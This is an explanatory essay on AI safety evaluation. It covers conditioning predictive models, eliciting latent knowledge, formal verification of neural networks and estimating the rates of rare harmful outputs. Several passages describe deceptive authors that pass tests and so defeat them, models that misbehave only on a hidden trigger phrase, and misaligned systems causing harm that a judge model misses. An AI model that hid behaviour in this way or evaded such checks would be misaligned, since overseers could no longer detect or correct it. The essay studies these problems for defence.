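Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem of hidden processes with a network that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the camera may still show a diamond. A user can condition the predictor only on observations, such as the camera showing a diamond, and so cannot condition it on the diamond being in the vault.

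A language model's "camera" is the process that puts text into its training set. Users can condition only on what this process would record. Adding a web address to the prompt makes the condition more precise, but the address is an observation too, and someone could have faked it.

When a user conditions on an observation, a good predictor infers which hidden circumstances would probably have produced it. The inference depends on the information the model already has. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, the condition is that Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, but if its data show that he grew up there, it might instead infer that there has been an earthquake.

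Conditioning on a fact weights each text by the probability that the fact holds, given the text. If a small program chooses an author and then writes a text, its developer can condition on the kind of author without calculating this weight, by running the program and discarding the runs where the author variable has the wrong value. A neural network may represent something similar to that variable, but its developers don't know where or in what form.

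Paul Christiano and his co-authors named the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report. One obvious approach is to train a second network to report hidden facts, using cases where people know the answer. But in all those cases, a network that reports what a person would believe after seeing the camera image gives the same answers as one that reports the facts.

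Hubinger and colleagues ask what people can safely do with a predictor without solving this problem. Their approach is to choose observations that strongly imply the desired facts. They agree that using the predictor directly for planning would probably require some access to its hidden knowledge. Without that access, a planner that picks the action predicted to show the largest number of happy people on camera could choose one that only makes people look happy.

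### How passing more tests can make matters worse

Choosing observations that imply a fact is harder than it sounds. Suppose a predictive model considers 1% of the possible authors of a text deceptive and the rest honest. Deceptive authors always pass a certain test, while honest ones pass it half the time, independently on each attempt. If the condition is that the author passes k tests, Bayes' rule gives the deceptive share as

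0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1/2)ᵏ)

| Tests passed | Share of deceptive authors | Average draws for rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 2% | 2 |
| 5 | 24% | 24 |
| 10 | 91% | 91 |
| 20 | 99.99% | 100 |

After ten passes, the author is deceptive in about 91% of samples. This is the exact conditioned distribution, so the sampler has made no error. A developer who looked only at the test results would see ten passes and no failures.

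The computation is also easy. The average number of draws never exceeds 100, because one author in a hundred always passes. With only honest authors, ten passes would take 1,024 draws on average and twenty would take about a million. A developer who knew how often honest authors pass could therefore treat unexpectedly quick success as a warning sign.

Each pass multiplies the odds of deception by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 2 here. If honest authors passed 99% of the time, ten passes would raise the deceptive share only from 1% to 1.1%. The result also depends on whether honest authors pass or fail each test independently. If half of them passed every test and the other half failed every test, the deceptive share after ten passes would be 2%. The danger is therefore greatest for hard tests that honest authors often fail by chance. A condition such as "solves this very hard problem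 convincingly" may be such a test.

A test aimed at deception can help, unlike more tests of the same kind. If deceptive authors passed such a test only a thousandth as often as honest ones, adding it to the ten would bring the deceptive share back to about 1%. But if a deceptive author writes exactly what an honest one would, no test of the text can distinguish them. They differ only in what they do later, such as in the continuation that the model predicts.

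### One reward, several conditions

Fine-tuning creates a related ambiguity. Jermyn gives the example of rewarding a model for text with positive sentiment. The trained model could behave as if people were kinder than the pretraining data suggested, or as if the law restricted what people may write. Either would make cheerful text more likely, but the first would also make stories about people helping each other more likely, while the second implies a society with little trust.

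With exact conditioning, the base model determines how likely each explanation of the text is. If it attributes cheerful text to kind societies three times as often as to censored ones, the conditioned distribution is 75% kind societies and 25% censored ones. A trained network could earn the same reward by writing only as if from a kind society, or only as if from a censored one.

A developer can look for prompts on which the two conditions would lead to different outputs. In a censored society, for example, a private diary might be much gloomier than a newspaper. But this only distinguishes between conditions the developer has thought of, and testing more outputs on the training prompts won't reveal the others.

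### Proving a property for all inputs

If a correct test checks every output, nobody has to prove anything about the network itself. A proof matters when the network answers without a final test, or when the desired property compares several outputs, such as "gives the same advice to users of every nationality".

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) is NP-complete. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The verification problem is NP-hard, and it belongs to NP because an input that violates the property can be checked quickly.

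A small construction shows why finding such an input is hard. If a, b and c are bits, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the clause "a or b or c", and replacing a with 1 − a gives "not a". A network can add up such terms to count how many clauses of a formula are true. Its inputs could also be fractions, but for x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether some input makes all these expressions zero and the count equal to the number of clauses is therefore the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

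Verifying a network is easy if we know which ReLUs are active, because the network is then linear and standard methods for linear inequalities apply. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues' algorithm starts by allowing ReLU outputs that don't match their inputs, corrects these mismatches as it searches, and splits the problem into cases only when necessary. It proved several properties of a family of 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

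Progress since then has been steady but has not reached anything like a full language model. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. They compared thirteen tools, while Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams. A typical task is to prove that changing an image of a handwritten digit by up to a given amount never alters the network's answer. The time limits for a benchmark's tasks can total at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 images.

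The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on the values in each layer from the limits on the layer before. If the final limits are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. Even after a successful proof, there can be a small gap between what was proved and how the network runs, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change whether an input very close to the boundary of a property satisfies it.

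Proving that a property of a language model holds "for all inputs" means covering far more than the inputs close to one image, since there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Verification also requires a formal definition of the property, and nobody has one for "harmful". A developer could use a classifier network as the definition, but the proof would then show only that the classifier never flags the model's output as harmful.

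### Estimating how rare bad outputs are

A developer who can't prove that bad outputs never occur can try to show that they are rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call this low probability estimation. The task is to estimate the chance that a random input produces an output with some testable property, when that chance is too small for ordinary sampling to detect.

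They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as the most likely to come next. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about four billion prompts (2³²) from each distribution, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs (2¹⁶), too few to expect even one example by random sampling.

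The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution q that makes the bad event more common, then corrects for this by weighting each prompt x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose q makes a one-in-a-million event happen half the time by making every prompt that causes it 500,000 times as likely. Each occurrence then counts as 1/500,000, and the average over all draws is one in a million. A few hundred draws are enough for a good estimate. But the ideal q is p conditioned on the bad event, so finding it is itself a conditioning problem.

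Wu and Hilton also tested methods that don't search for bad inputs. One records the network's internal values on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. With n prompts, this gives n² artificial records. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

They defend this approach with the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that hash. This is consistent with the equivalence between approximate counting and sampling, because the equivalence also requires accurate estimates when part of the input is fixed. Treating the hash as random no longer gives an accurate estimate when only a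 few bits of the input remain free.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a different measure of error. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events, so it estimated their probability as zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten events make a one-in-a-billion event. It was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. When underestimates mattered much more, as they might for a catastrophic failure, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate.

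Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since developed a method that needs no sampling for some networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes its averages, correlations and higher-order statistics. (Hilton's earlier co-author is Gabriel Wu.) The researchers tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. The relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about two in a million, and that many samples would almost always miss an event that rare. However, these networks had random weights, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem.

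### Harmful answers from deployed-style models

Single tokens are a poor measure of harm, so other researchers have measured whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

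To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues change a model's internal activations so that it complies more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. This method needs a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct sampling, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The estimates also show that the chance of a harmful answer can differ greatly between similar prompts. An ordinary rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

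A large deployment will include prompts far worse than any in a small test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be. For each prompt, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer. They find that for the worst prompts, −log p tends to fall as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of a hundred prompts has p = e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, and the worst of a thousand has p = e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. The pattern then predicts e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, for the worst of 10,000 and e⁻², or 14%, for the worst of 100,000.

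They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute. The method assumes that deployment prompts have the same distribution as test prompts, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model.

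The choice of prompt distribution can greatly change the estimate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often artificial prompts lead to runaway answers of 20,000 tokens or more. For one Nvidia model, the estimate was 54.5% with one distribution of prompts and 0.93% with another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they could query only from outside, they estimated about 0.03% from 3,700 runs. They stress that such figures can be used to compare models but don't predict how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

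Wu and Hilton hope these methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well only in training. The developer would choose a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. If a model misbehaved only in response to one twenty-token phrase, a random prompt of that length would match it about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. Sampling could not find such a phrase, so the developer would have to estimate the chance from the structure of the network.

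All these estimates still require someone or something to recognise a bad output. Angell and colleagues use a language model as the judge and warn that a capable enough misaligned system could cause harm that the judge misses. In the ten-test example, an estimator that used those tests as its judge would count every deceptive author as good.
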